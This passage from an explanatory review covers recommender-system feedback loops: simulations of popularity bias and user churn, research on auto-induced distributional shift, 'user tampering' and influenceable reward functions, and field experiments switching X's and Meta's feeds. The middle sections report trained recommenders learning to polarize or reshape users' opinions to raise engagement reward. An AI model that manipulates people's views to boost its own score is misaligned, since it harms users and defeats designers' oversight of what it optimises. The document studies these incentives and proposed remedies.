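Mansoury and colleagues state that the shift is in how the system represents users, not in their intrinsic preferences. A simulated woman picks a film because of its rank, whatever her tastes, and the recommender then treats her choice as evidence of what she likes. If this happened to a real user, later recommendations might fit her actual tastes less well.

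Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, found the opposite trend in popularity. They also used MovieLens, with simulated users who had no preferences and chose at random from each list of recommendations for 150 steps. The first recommendations were much more popular than the films in a user's history, but later recommendations became less popular for almost every user.

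The decline was much weaker in a large commercial recommender that they tested in the same way. Users began with one random item, on average at the 50th percentile of popularity, and the first recommendation took them to about the 83rd, which accounted for almost all of the system's popularity bias. After 50 steps they were still at the 83rd on average, and 41% of the paths sloped upwards.

The main difference from Mansoury and colleagues' simulation is that Yao and colleagues never retrained the model during a run. They updated each user's profile after every choice, but one user's choices could not make a film appear more often in other users' recommendations. Users also never received the same film twice. This gradually uses up the most popular films, though Yao and colleagues expect it to matter little in a large catalogue.

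*On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) describes a simulation in which users picked at random from a list of 30 items and the recommender was retrained on their choices in every round. Popularity bias grew over time with some recommenders, which suggests that retraining can increase the bias even when users do not favour the top of the list. Re-ranking the lists to make room for less popular items had a lasting effect if the researchers set its strength appropriately.

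### When poorly served users leave

The simulations so far keep the same users from beginning to end. On a real platform, people who get poor recommendations may leave, which can greatly change the mix of users even if the groups start out almost equal.

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) illustrates this with 1,000 users, 495 in Group 1 and 505 in Group 2. The platform has a 40% chance of recommending something to a member of Group 1 and a 50% chance for a member of Group 2, who are slightly more interested in its content. Anyone who receives no recommendation leaves, and a new user replaces them. Newcomers tend to resemble existing users, so the chance that a newcomer belongs to Group 1 equals that group's current share.

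Suppose every user faces this test once per round. In the first round, about 297 members of Group 1 leave and 272 join, which reduces the group to 470. It falls to about 445 after the second round and 263 after the tenth, and continues to shrink towards zero. If 30% of Group 1 and 70% of Group 2 support the cycle lane, support among users rises from 50% to 59% over those ten rounds without anyone changing their mind.

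The result depends on the rule for newcomers as well as on the recommendations. If newcomers came equally from both groups, Group 1 would settle at about 455 members. The recommender would still drive away more of that group's members, but the losses would not compound.

### Assumptions about choices and opinions

Yao and colleagues tested how much the choice rule matters. In the commercial recommender, simulated users with a strong preference for popular items soon received the most popular ones, while users who avoided popular items moved towards items of middling popularity.

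Other results depend on the rule in less obvious ways. The drift of women's profiles in Mansoury and colleagues' simulation depends on users accepting films regardless of taste, and it would presumably be smaller if they turned down films they disliked. In the Amazon simulation, the rule for independent choices does not affect the collective Gini of 0.95 at full adoption, because nobody uses it during those two years. But it does affect the Gini of 0.71 without recommendations, and therefore the difference between the two. The rule also leaves out price, brand loyalty and the appeal of novelty, omissions that Barlacchi and colleagues listed as limitations in 2025.

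These simulations would not show how far opinions move even if they modelled users' choices perfectly. Chaney and colleagues assume fixed tastes, and the users in the Amazon and MovieLens simulations have no beliefs for a recommendation to change, even though their behaviour can shift a great deal.

De Pasquale and colleagues include users' opinions in another of their examples, but as in the mathematical models, the modeller has to choose how strongly each recommendation changes those opinions. Records of what people bought or watched do not show how strong this effect should be.

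A model can also exaggerate opinion shifts by leaving out processes that limit them. In *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society* (2024), Trilling points out that typical filter-bubble models, if extrapolated, predict full radicalization within a short period. This has not happened widely, although the technology has been in use for years. Trilling attributes the difference to other processes that dampen the loop. Users who get bored with similar recommendations go elsewhere, and the first article on a subject may change a reader's mind more than the tenth.

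## What training rewards when opinions can be moved

In Rossi and colleagues' model, a reader's opinion shifts as a by-product of the recommender's selections. The shift leads to more clicks, but the recommender has no rule that favours changing opinions.

Training can also favour influence more directly. Suppose the newspaper's engineers try hundreds of ways of choosing articles for their app and keep the one that gets the most taps over six months. If committed supporters of the cycle lane tap more than undecided readers do, a method that turns undecided readers into supporters will beat an equally accurate one that leaves them undecided. The engineers may therefore select for influence without noticing.

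A recommendation system that influences opinions only as a by-product can push them in any direction, including ones that make users tap less. If training rewards the influence, the system pushes opinions toward those that yield a higher score, and better training should make this influence stronger.

### Raising accuracy by changing the users

A recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a system's incoming data caused by the system's own outputs. This includes changes in what existing users like and changes in the mix of users when some leave, known as composition shifts.

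For example, suppose the newspaper app predicts taps with 90% accuracy for 600 committed readers and 60% accuracy for 400 undecided ones, or 78% overall. If 200 undecided readers leave, overall accuracy rises to 82.5% even though the model hasn't improved. A system can also change its own data in a welcome way, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so prevents the crashes it predicts.

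Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve measured performance, and hidden if the system learns as though the incentive did not exist. A model trained only to predict the next click is not rewarded for making tomorrow's readers more predictable, so that incentive is normally hidden. The researchers worried that engineers might unknowingly rely on the incentive staying hidden, then reveal it by changing the training procedure.

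In the first of two deliberately simple tests, a model predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. However, a guess above 0.5 for one number makes the other exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, always guessing zero gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. Always guessing just above 0.5 for the first number adds about 0.25 to its error but removes all of the error on the second, for a total of about 1.25. A model passes the test if it keeps guessing zero anyway.

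In the second test, a learner chooses each round to "defect" or "cooperate". Defecting earns half a point more in the current round, while cooperating earns a full point more in the next one. Always cooperating earns 0 points per round, and always defecting earns −0.5. The researchers used myopic learners, which count only the current round's points and should therefore defect. Cooperation represents influence because it gives up some points now to create better conditions later.

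Ordinary training almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Many learners now failed, although each still trained only on the current round. Failures were more common in larger populations and when copying was more frequent.

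One reason is that the copying step can evaluate learners over a longer period than their own training does. When the researchers replaced it with a procedure that summed rewards over a chosen number of rounds, cooperation emerged only if that number was greater than one.

The other reason is a correlation in the data. Krueger and colleagues demonstrated it with Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action brings. If both actions were equally common in the previous round, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −0.5. But a learner mostly repeats its previous action. Most of its defections follow a defection and earn −0.5, while most of its cooperative moves follow cooperation and earn 0, so cooperating can look at least as good. In 10 of 30 runs, a Q-learner that gave no weight to future rewards cooperated most of the time. This required a special starting point,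 including one made-up record of a bad result from defecting. Without that starting point, the learner always ended up defecting.

A news app that has used the same policy for months could have similar data. It would have shown favourable articles mostly to readers whom earlier favourable articles had influenced, and a model trained on those records might overrate such articles.

The researchers' remedy, context swapping, rotates learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that gives up reward to improve one copy has moved to another by the time the benefit arrives, so a different learner receives it. Swapping reduced failures in both tests to near the level of ordinary training, although small populations with very frequent copying still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

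Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article increased the user type's interest in its topic, and users came back more often if the top article interested them. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but changed users' interests faster and further. The mix of users also shifted faster, and typically ended up as a single type. Recommenders trained this way caused more change than equally accurate ones trained normally when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below. This suggests that only fairly capable systems could exploit the incentive.

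Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift in this simulation. The researchers think the method is a poor fit for the simulation because the copies develop different user populations, and a policy that works in one may not work in another. A real platform would have a similar problem, since groups of users diverge and also talk to each other.

### User tampering

Krueger and colleagues studied systems that were not supposed to optimise for future rewards, but many recommenders trained by reinforcement learning are deliberately trained to increase future engagement. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) argue in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* that such a recommender could therefore earn a higher reward by influencing its users. They call it user tampering when the system changes people's opinions as part of a policy that maximises long-term engagement.

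In a causal diagram of tampering, a recommendation affects the user's interests, the interests affect later clicks, and the clicks determine the reward. The system doesn't record these interests directly, but its record of past clicks reflects them. Tampering is learnable if the system can raise its expected reward along this path. The system exploits tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. This comparison separates influence that training rewarded from influence that is a by-product, but it can only be made in a simulation, where the effect on users can be switched off.

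In their simulation, a recommender chooses 30 posts for each user from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Following research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization, the researchers assumed that each post from the opposing side raises a user's chance of clicking on posts from their own side, up to 75%.

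The trained recommender treated left-wing users in three phases. It first tested their reactions with centrist and left-wing posts, then showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked, and spent roughly the second half showing them left-wing posts. It treated right-wing users the same way, with left and right swapped. It showed centrists, whom it could not polarize in the simulation, posts that suited them. The same phases appeared with users whose preferences were not included in training.

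Showing a user right-wing posts to make them click more on left-wing ones increases total clicks only if the effect is large enough. Thirty left-wing posts at a 40% click rate would bring 12 clicks. If eight of the 30 posts were right-wing instead, those eight would bring 0.8 clicks, so the remaining 22 would have to bring more than 11.2. That would require the user's click rate on left-wing posts to rise above 51%. At the limit of 75%, the total would be 17.3 clicks. At 45%, it would be 10.7, fewer than if the recommender had shown only left-wing posts.

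A much simpler policy, which recommended posts at random ten times and then kept to the most successful source, earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept arriving at the polarizing policy even though a nearly equal alternative existed. The similar rewards also mean that deliberate polarization had only a small advantage, which noisier data might have hidden. The researchers' version of Q-learning is guaranteed to approach the best policy, unlike the neural networks in large recommenders. They acknowledge that their simulation is very abstract and reveals little about how tampering would look in a real system.

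Most methods for preventing reward tampering, in which a system changes the process that scores it, do not work against user tampering. In user tampering, the system changes the user, while the scoring stays the same at one point per click. Most of the proposed fixes require that the data the system uses to choose its actions contain no information about a person's true preferences. A recommender cannot meet that condition because it needs clicks to learn what people like. One fix could be adapted by modeling the user's preferences at the start and rewarding recommendations that fit the model, whatever she later clicks. But if she became interested in politics through her own reading, the recommender would still treat her as uninterested.

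### Scoring actions by a view that changes

That difficulty also raises the question of which preferences a system should serve when a person's preferences change, which is a matter of values as well as engineering. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) developed a formal model of this question in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their model extends the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process consists of situations, actions, the probabilities of moving between situations, and a reward for each step.

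A dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds the person's cognitive state, θ, to the standard Markov decision process. This state includes anything that affects how the person judges the system's actions, such as beliefs, tastes or mood. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ, so the same person can score the same action differently at different times.

In their main example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially objects and scores exposure at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores further exposure at +100. Over three steps, the totals are:

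| Policy and scoring rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Expose Bob; score by his view at the time | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Expose Bob; score by his original view | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Real-time reward scores each step by the view Bob holds at the time. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning use something close to it, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. For Bob, influence gives a total reward of 100 × (H − 2) over H steps, which is zero at two steps and positive from the third onwards.

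Even if Bob's first score were −1,000 instead of −100, to reflect how much he hated the idea, influencing him would still yield more total reward from the twelfth step on. Carroll and colleagues add that if the original Bob may exaggerate his score to prevent the change, the altered Bob may exaggerate his to keep it, so the scores never reach stable values.

Real-time reward can even favour an action that every version of a person opposes. In another of their examples, a person originally scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but scores them at 25 and 20 once their views have been altered. They prefer inaction by five points in both cases. Three steps of inaction bring a total of 15, while influencing the person twice and then doing nothing brings 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the altered person scores everything higher. A recommender rewarded for clicks could likewise favour changes that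 make people click more.

Scoring every step by the person's original view protects Bob if he starts out opposed to conspiracy theories. But if he already believes them when he starts using the system, his original view scores exposure at +100, so the highest-scoring policy is to keep exposing him. If he later abandoned the theories by chance, that policy would draw him back in despite his new objections. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking people for their views again at intervals may not solve it, since Bob would say that he wants to stay as he is.

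Training a system to serve people's original views does not remove the incentive to change them, either. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet, even though doing so would change his view, and then keep him writing while he is miserable.

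Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference from how a person's views would have developed if the system had done nothing. By their definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best under it causes such a difference. An objective that rewarded only random recommendations would therefore count as creating an incentive if those recommendations happened to change people's views. Unlike Kasirzadeh and Evans's test, this definition does not separate rewarded influence from influence that is only a by-product.

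### Longer and shorter planning horizons

The planning horizon is the number of future steps that count towards a system's score. Cutting it to one step would prevent the system from converting Bob, since only the initial −100 would count. Researchers have disagreed about whether shorter horizons are safer in general, and Carroll and colleagues reconcile their views by separating three effects.

A longer horizon allows more kinds of influence, because a system cannot learn a ten-step method of persuasion if its training covers only five steps. It also gives the gains from influence more time to make up for the initial loss. Carroll and colleagues studied a simple class of cases in which a user has two possible views and cannot return from the second to the first. They proved that influence is always the best policy over a long enough horizon if it raises the long-run average real-time reward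 by some fixed amount, however small.

But a longer horizon also lets training account for delayed harms. Misleading headlines, for example, earn clicks today but make readers distrust the feed later. A system trained only to get the next click will keep using them, but it may learn to stop if training also counts what users do over the following weeks. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding such clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

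These effects can combine so that influencing users earns more than doing nothing only when the horizon is neither too short nor too long. Suppose influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero, while doing nothing earns 1 point per step. After five steps, influence has earned 4 points and inaction 5. Influence leads by 10 to 6 after six steps and stays ahead through step 15, then falls behind permanently. An engineer who extended the horizon from five steps to ten would therefore introduce an incentive to influence users, but one who extended it to 20 would not.

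It can also be hard to tell what horizon a system has. A recommender that always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, as YouTube's did in 2016, chooses one video at a time and does no explicit planning. But the watch time that follows a video depends on what the recommender shows next, and each retraining updates the predictions to reflect its current behaviour. Choosing videos by the new predictions then changes that behaviour again.

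This alternation is a standard reinforcement learning method called policy iteration. Carroll and colleagues argue that it will eventually reach the policy that maximises watch time over the session, if the predictions are accurate enough. The effective horizon is therefore the period covered by the longest-term measure the model predicts. In practice, errors in the predictions, changing users and rules that add variety to the feed could weaken the effect, and Carroll and colleagues note that nobody has studied how much.

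### Eight ways to define the right behaviour

If no horizon removes every bad incentive, a developer could try to choose a better objective. Carroll and colleagues compare eight:

| Objective | How it scores the system's actions | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the view held at each step | Converts Bob if the horizon is three steps or more |
| Final reward | Every step by the view held at the end | Converts Bob even with a horizon of one step |
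| Initial reward | Every step by the view held at the start | Locks in Bob's beliefs if he starts as a conspiracy theorist |
| Natural shifts reward | By the views the person would have held without the system | Pushes the would-be poet into a life he hates |
| Constrained real-time reward | By the current view, allowing only policies that leave views to develop as they would have anyway | Rules out welcome influence and often leaves only inaction |
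| Myopic reward | By the current view, counting only the next step | Uses clickbait |
| Privileged reward | By one view that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose that view, and serving it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Accepts only policies that every possible view rates at least as highly as inaction, and picks one that no other such policy improves on | Often leaves only inaction, as with Bob |

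Final reward is appealing because people often judge better in hindsight. It also resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate an answer after reading it. But it gives the person's earlier views no weight, so any change that leaves the person satisfied counts as a success. Natural shifts reward is close to the "safe shifts" method that Carroll and other colleagues proposed in 2022. It avoids simple lock-in by letting the standard develop as the person's views would have without the system, but it cannot help someone whose views would have developed badly on their own.

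The researchers' own proposal is ParetoUD, short for "Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable". It works well for someone stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher, if her present self and both possible future selves agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome. The system may then encourage either career. If the possible selves disagree more deeply, the system must do nothing.

Another example suggests that a better formula would not be enough. Diana dislikes her AI trainer's nudges to exercise when she is tired but welcomes them when she is energised. Carroll and colleagues give her the same numbers and transitions as Bob. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, and no rule that uses only the numbers can do both. To treat them differently, a system would need more information about why one change is acceptable and the other is not, which requires a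 judgement about legitimate influence that the numbers do not contain.

These examples prove that each objective can fail under reward values the researchers chose. They do not show how often failures would occur among real users.

### Whether real recommenders meet the conditions

Training produces rewarded influence only if it finds actions that change people and the change brings in more reward than is given up to cause it. A longer planning horizon makes one of these conditions easier to meet and the other harder.

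Suppose a reader normally taps on 5% of the articles she sees. The newspaper app shows her 100 articles chosen to change her views, and she taps on only three of them, two fewer than usual. If training counts only the next 50 articles, her tap rate must rise to 9% to make up the difference. If it counts the next 10,000, a rise to 5.02% is enough. But to reinforce the strategy, training would have to link that tiny rise to 100 articles she saw months earlier, despite everything else that happened in between.

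Published descriptions suggest that many recommenders still have short horizons. *RecoMind* (2025), which presents a reinforcement learning system for recommendations, describes traditional recommenders as typically choosing one step at a time to maximise immediate responses such as clicks. It calls switching to reinforcement learning costly and risky for companies with existing systems, and the improvements it reports are within a session, meaning one continuous visit. The feed code in xAI's *x algorithm* also scores posts one at a time. Carroll and colleagues' argument implies that retraining such a system would give it a long horizon only if some of the predicted responses depended on later recommendations.

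Training horizons are getting longer, however. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) trains the stage that gathers candidate items to maximise the total reward over a session, with later responses counting for less. Conventional models were slightly better at retrieving the items that users went on to choose, but the session-trained model scored highest on long-term value, which the researchers estimated from logged data using a model of users' feedback. It also retrieved fewer items associated with negative long-term outcomes than a model trained to predict the next interaction. Longer-term training can therefore improve long-term value by avoiding items that people regret, without changing anyone's opinions.

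Some companies have trained recommenders to influence what users do beyond a single session. Carroll and colleagues cite work from 2023 on using reinforcement learning to keep users coming back to a short-video service with about a billion users. They wrote in 2024 that it was still unknown whether real recommenders learn harmful long-term strategies.

Such strategies are difficult to find even in test environments. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) compares two standard reinforcement learning algorithms with a new method that adds a large language model. The standard algorithms earned reasonable rewards in single rounds but kept users engaged for much less time than the new method, and they struggled with repetitive content and changing preferences. If they fail to learn the obvious benefits of variety, they would probably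 also fail to learn how to persuade users gradually. But the new method did better in both environments tested, so newer systems may overcome this limit.

There is less evidence on whether recommenders can influence opinions enough to increase the reward they are trained on, partly because engagement records can make existing tastes look new. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) analyses a field experiment in which a platform temporarily boosted videos of celebrities reminding people to go to sleep. In its framework, the recommender may have underestimated how much some users already liked such videos. The system learns from these users' responses during the boost and can continue to show them more of the videos after it ends. Exposure and clicks would then stay higher even though nobody's tastes had changed.

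## Experiments that switch a live feed on or off

Some platforms offer both an algorithmic feed, in which the recommender chooses and orders the posts, and a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Researchers can test directly whether the recommender changes opinions by randomly assigning people to one feed or the other, waiting a few weeks, and asking both groups the same questions.

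In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*) switched X's feed algorithm on or off for users, without the company's cooperation. Earlier experiments had only switched an algorithm off for people who already used it. Some X users had already opted out of the algorithm, so the researchers could also test the effect of switching it on.

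### The design of the X experiment

The survey company YouGov contacted 13,265 members of its US panel. Of these, 6,043 used X at least several times a month, agreed to take part and completed a first survey in July 2023. Initially, 76% of the participants used the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds with equal probability and paid them a few dollars to stay on it until a second survey about seven weeks later. The 4,965 people who completed that survey form the main sample.

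Of the 1,206 people in this sample who began on the chronological feed, 580 had to switch to the algorithmic feed and 626 stayed. Comparing these two groups gives the effect of switching the algorithm on. Of the 3,759 who began on the algorithmic feed, 1,841 had to switch to the chronological feed and 1,918 stayed, and comparing them gives the effect of switching the algorithm off.

The researchers could not force participants to use their assigned feed, but about 85% said they used it always or most of the time. Among those who also ran a browser extension that recorded their setting, 89% were on the assigned feed. The main estimates compare people by assigned feed, whether or not they used it, because dropping those who didn't would undo the random assignment. Separate estimates for people who complied were very similar.

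Between the two surveys, 1,078 people (18%) dropped out. The rate was almost the same for both assigned feeds, but people who had to change feeds left slightly more often than people who did not. This could change who was left in the sample in a way that looks like a change in opinion, for instance if liberals who disliked the algorithmic feed quit the study. To check, Gauthier and colleagues calculated Lee bounds, which trim the group that kept more of its members until both groups have lost the same share, once by removing the highest answers and once by removing the lowest. They concluded that dropouts did not drive the results.

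### Opinions after seven weeks

The table shows how the four groups answered the second survey and whom they followed on X. The figures are percentages of users, except in the first row, which gives an average score out of 100.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
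| Finds investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Uses X no less than before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Follows conservative accounts | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Switching the algorithm on raised the priority that people gave to issues Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points. It made them 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to hold a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president. They were also 5.2 points less likely to cut back on X. (Some of these differences do not quite match the table because of rounding.)

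With so many questions, a few differences could arise by chance, so Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current news into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved this index 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). In Dolan's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026), Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, calls the effects small by the usual conventions but notes that they emerged after just seven weeks.

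Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

After seven weeks, the algorithm had changed how people judged particular issues and events, but it had no detectable effect on party identification or on affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and towards the other side. The estimate for the two combined was −0.004 SD.

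Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The index moved by only 0.017 SD, if anything towards the conservative side. The reported P value of 0.453 implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. A reversal of 0.12 SD lies far outside that interval, so small sample size alone does not explain the missing effect.

On several questions, the people who had switched the algorithm on ended up close to those who had used it all along. For example, anti-Zelensky sentiment was 40.9% in the first group and 41.0% in the second. This would happen if the algorithm's influence built up within weeks and then leveled off. But the two groups differed before the experiment began, so the match could be a coincidence.

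### Accounts that users keep following

To explain the asymmetry, Gauthier and colleagues used the browser extension to save the first 100 posts in both versions of a user's feed, then labelled the posts with a language model. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% of the chronological feed to 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. The type of source changed more. The share of posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

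Some users then followed the accounts they had come across. The researchers collected lists of followed accounts from 2,387 participants who shared their account names. Switching the algorithm on increased following of conservative activists by 0.18 SD but did not significantly affect following of liberal accounts or news outlets. Switching it off did not significantly change whom people followed.

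The chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so new follows change it too. The extension recorded both feeds, so the researchers could check what people who had switched the algorithm on would see if they returned to the chronological feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed was 9 percentage points higher for them than for people who had never switched, a relative increase of 60%. The first survey had shown no such difference. Relatively few people ran the extension, and the 95% interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points.

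The mechanism proposed to explain these results is that the algorithm changes which accounts people follow. A user who switches it on might see an activist's posts, like them and follow the account. If she later returns to the chronological feed, she still sees that activist's posts. People who have used the algorithm for years already follow such accounts, so they continue to see many of the posts they respond to after switching it off. X's recommender also draws on followed accounts, so a new follow can change the algorithmic feed too. This creates a small feedback loop for each user even if X never retrains the model.

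Taking a recommender away from people whose opinions it has already changed does not restore the opinions they would have held without it. Suppose 48% of the newspaper app's readers support the cycle lane, and 46% would have supported it without the app. The newspaper now gives a random half of its readers a plain chronological list, but they keep following the columnists the app recommended. Seven weeks later, support is still 48% in both halves, so the experiment finds no difference even though the app has raised support by two points.

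The experiment did not directly test whether the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed, because nobody in it switched the algorithm on and then off again. *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), a press summary from Nature Asia, states that they do persist, but this is an inference. A direct test would switch the algorithm on and then off for randomly chosen people and survey them again some months later. Opinions might fade even if people keep following the same accounts.

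### Whether the chronological users were different

The effects of switching the algorithmic feed on and off were measured in different people. The 24% who began on the chronological feed had actively rejected the default. If such people are easier to influence, or respond differently to the same posts, that might explain the asymmetry, rather than the order in which people used the two feeds.

Chronological users were on average a year and a half older than the other group, and more of them were white (82% against 77%) and college-educated (63% against 56%). They also used X more often, and more of them used it for serious news.

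Gauthier and colleagues first tested this explanation by reweighting the participants so that the chronological users matched the algorithmic users on such characteristics, and vice versa. The asymmetry remained. They then used the first survey to predict how likely each person was to have chosen the chronological feed. If that type of person reacts more strongly to a change of feed, people with a high predicted probability should do so even if they had kept the default. Reactions did not differ significantly with this predicted probability, but they did differ with the feed people had actually been using.

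Both checks cover only what the survey measured. Two people of the same age, education and habits may differ in their desire for control, which could affect both their choice of feed and their reaction to new posts. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. This problem does not affect the comparison of 580 people with 626, because who switched was random. The evidence that the algorithm shifted the opinions of people who had been using the chronological feed is therefore stronger than the evidence for why switching the algorithm off had no effect.

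Many of the chronological users had presumably used the algorithm before too, since they were already active on X, where it had been the default. The experiment measures the effect of seven weeks of the algorithm on such people, which may be larger or smaller than its effect on new users.

### The Meta experiment during the 2020 election

The best-known earlier experiment switched off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram. Andrew Guess and colleagues, a team of outside academics and Meta employees, published it in *Science* in 2023. Iyer (2023) describes the design in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Meta recruited adult US users through invitations at the top of their feeds in August 2020. The team randomly assigned volunteers to keep the algorithmic feed or switch to a chronological one, and asked them to complete five surveys. The treatment ran from 24 September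 to 23 December, spanning the presidential election on 3 November.

Users given the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms and gave fewer likes and comments, and some moved to TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, the share of posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from politically opposed sources fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Uncivil content fell by almost half, but content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Still, the team found no significant effect on affective polarization, polarization over issues, knowledge of the election or political participation.

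The Meta and X experiments both found that switching the algorithm off left attitudes roughly unchanged, and the X experiment found no effect on affective polarization in either direction. On X, opinions about current events and policy priorities shifted among people who switched the algorithm on, a group the Meta experiment didn't have. Its participants had already been using the algorithm, some probably for years, and those who switched to a chronological feed kept their friends, pages and groups. Messing, a researcher at New York University, pointed out in a letter about the Meta studies that the systems recommending them may themselves polarize the networks people form.

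The Meta result therefore leaves open whether Facebook's algorithm ever influenced its users, and the X result cannot settle the question because the platforms differ in what people post and what the ranking favours. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), a collection of expert reactions, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that X's algorithm promoted the most engaging content, which in the United States in 2023 happened to be more conservative. If so, the shift was a by-product of optimising for engagement, and the same method could push opinions the other way elsewhere.

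Experiments in which people deactivate Facebook offer some support for the idea that followed accounts matter, since deactivation removes those accounts along with the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivation reduced political polarization. In another, run for six weeks before the 2020 election, deactivation lowered self-reported net votes for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. These studies cannot isolate the role of followed accounts, because deactivation also gives people more free time and cuts them off from friends' news.

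### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

During the Meta experiment, the company changed the comparison group's algorithm. It introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" measures to limit false claims of voter fraud and other harmful content around the election. Guess and colleagues did not report these measures. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues argued that readers might therefore draw the wrong conclusion about Facebook's ordinary algorithm.

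Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to count how often people viewed articles from trustworthy and untrustworthy news outlets. After election day, the untrustworthy share of views fell by about 24%. Guess and colleagues had reported a 40.9% lower share of untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. The temporary measures could have caused a considerable part of that gap.

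As a rough calculation, suppose the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts in some period and the algorithmic feed about 59. If the emergency measures had cut the number in the algorithmic feed by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78, and the gap between the feeds would have been 22% instead of 41%. Measures that began after the election, which came 40 days into the 90-day experiment, would explain less of the gap. But Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the measures' effect. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently.

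The comparison group's feed may have changed more than once. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures*, describes 12 of the 63 measures from a leaked congressional memo that he helped to write. On 30 November, Meta withdrew a measure that lowered the ranking of posts that matched keywords for voter fraud. In December, it withdrew others that reduced the reach of likely hate speech or of users who repeatedly posted false content. So some participants may have seen an ordinary feed, a restricted one and a less restricted one within three months. The public does not know the timing or effect of most of the measures.

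Jackson reports that Guess and colleagues stood by their process and results, and pointed out that they had described their findings more cautiously than Meta had. The original paper had also warned, as Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge, that a different ranking system might give different results. This defence is partly reasonable, because random assignment still makes the comparison between the two feeds valid for those three months. But readers could not tell from a general warning that the algorithm changed during the experiment.

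The criticism applies most directly to what people saw. Bagchi and colleagues did not estimate how the emergency measures affected attitudes, although they warned that other results might also fail to replicate. The experiment could have missed an effect on opinions if the ordinary algorithm would have moved them more than the restricted one did. The same measures overlapped with other studies from the project. In one, researchers removed posts by sources that had repeatedly spread falsehoods and found no change in beliefs. *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), an analysis published by the University of Technology Sydney, points out that this study tested extra removals on a platform that Meta was already cleaning up, and removed only about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user saw each day.

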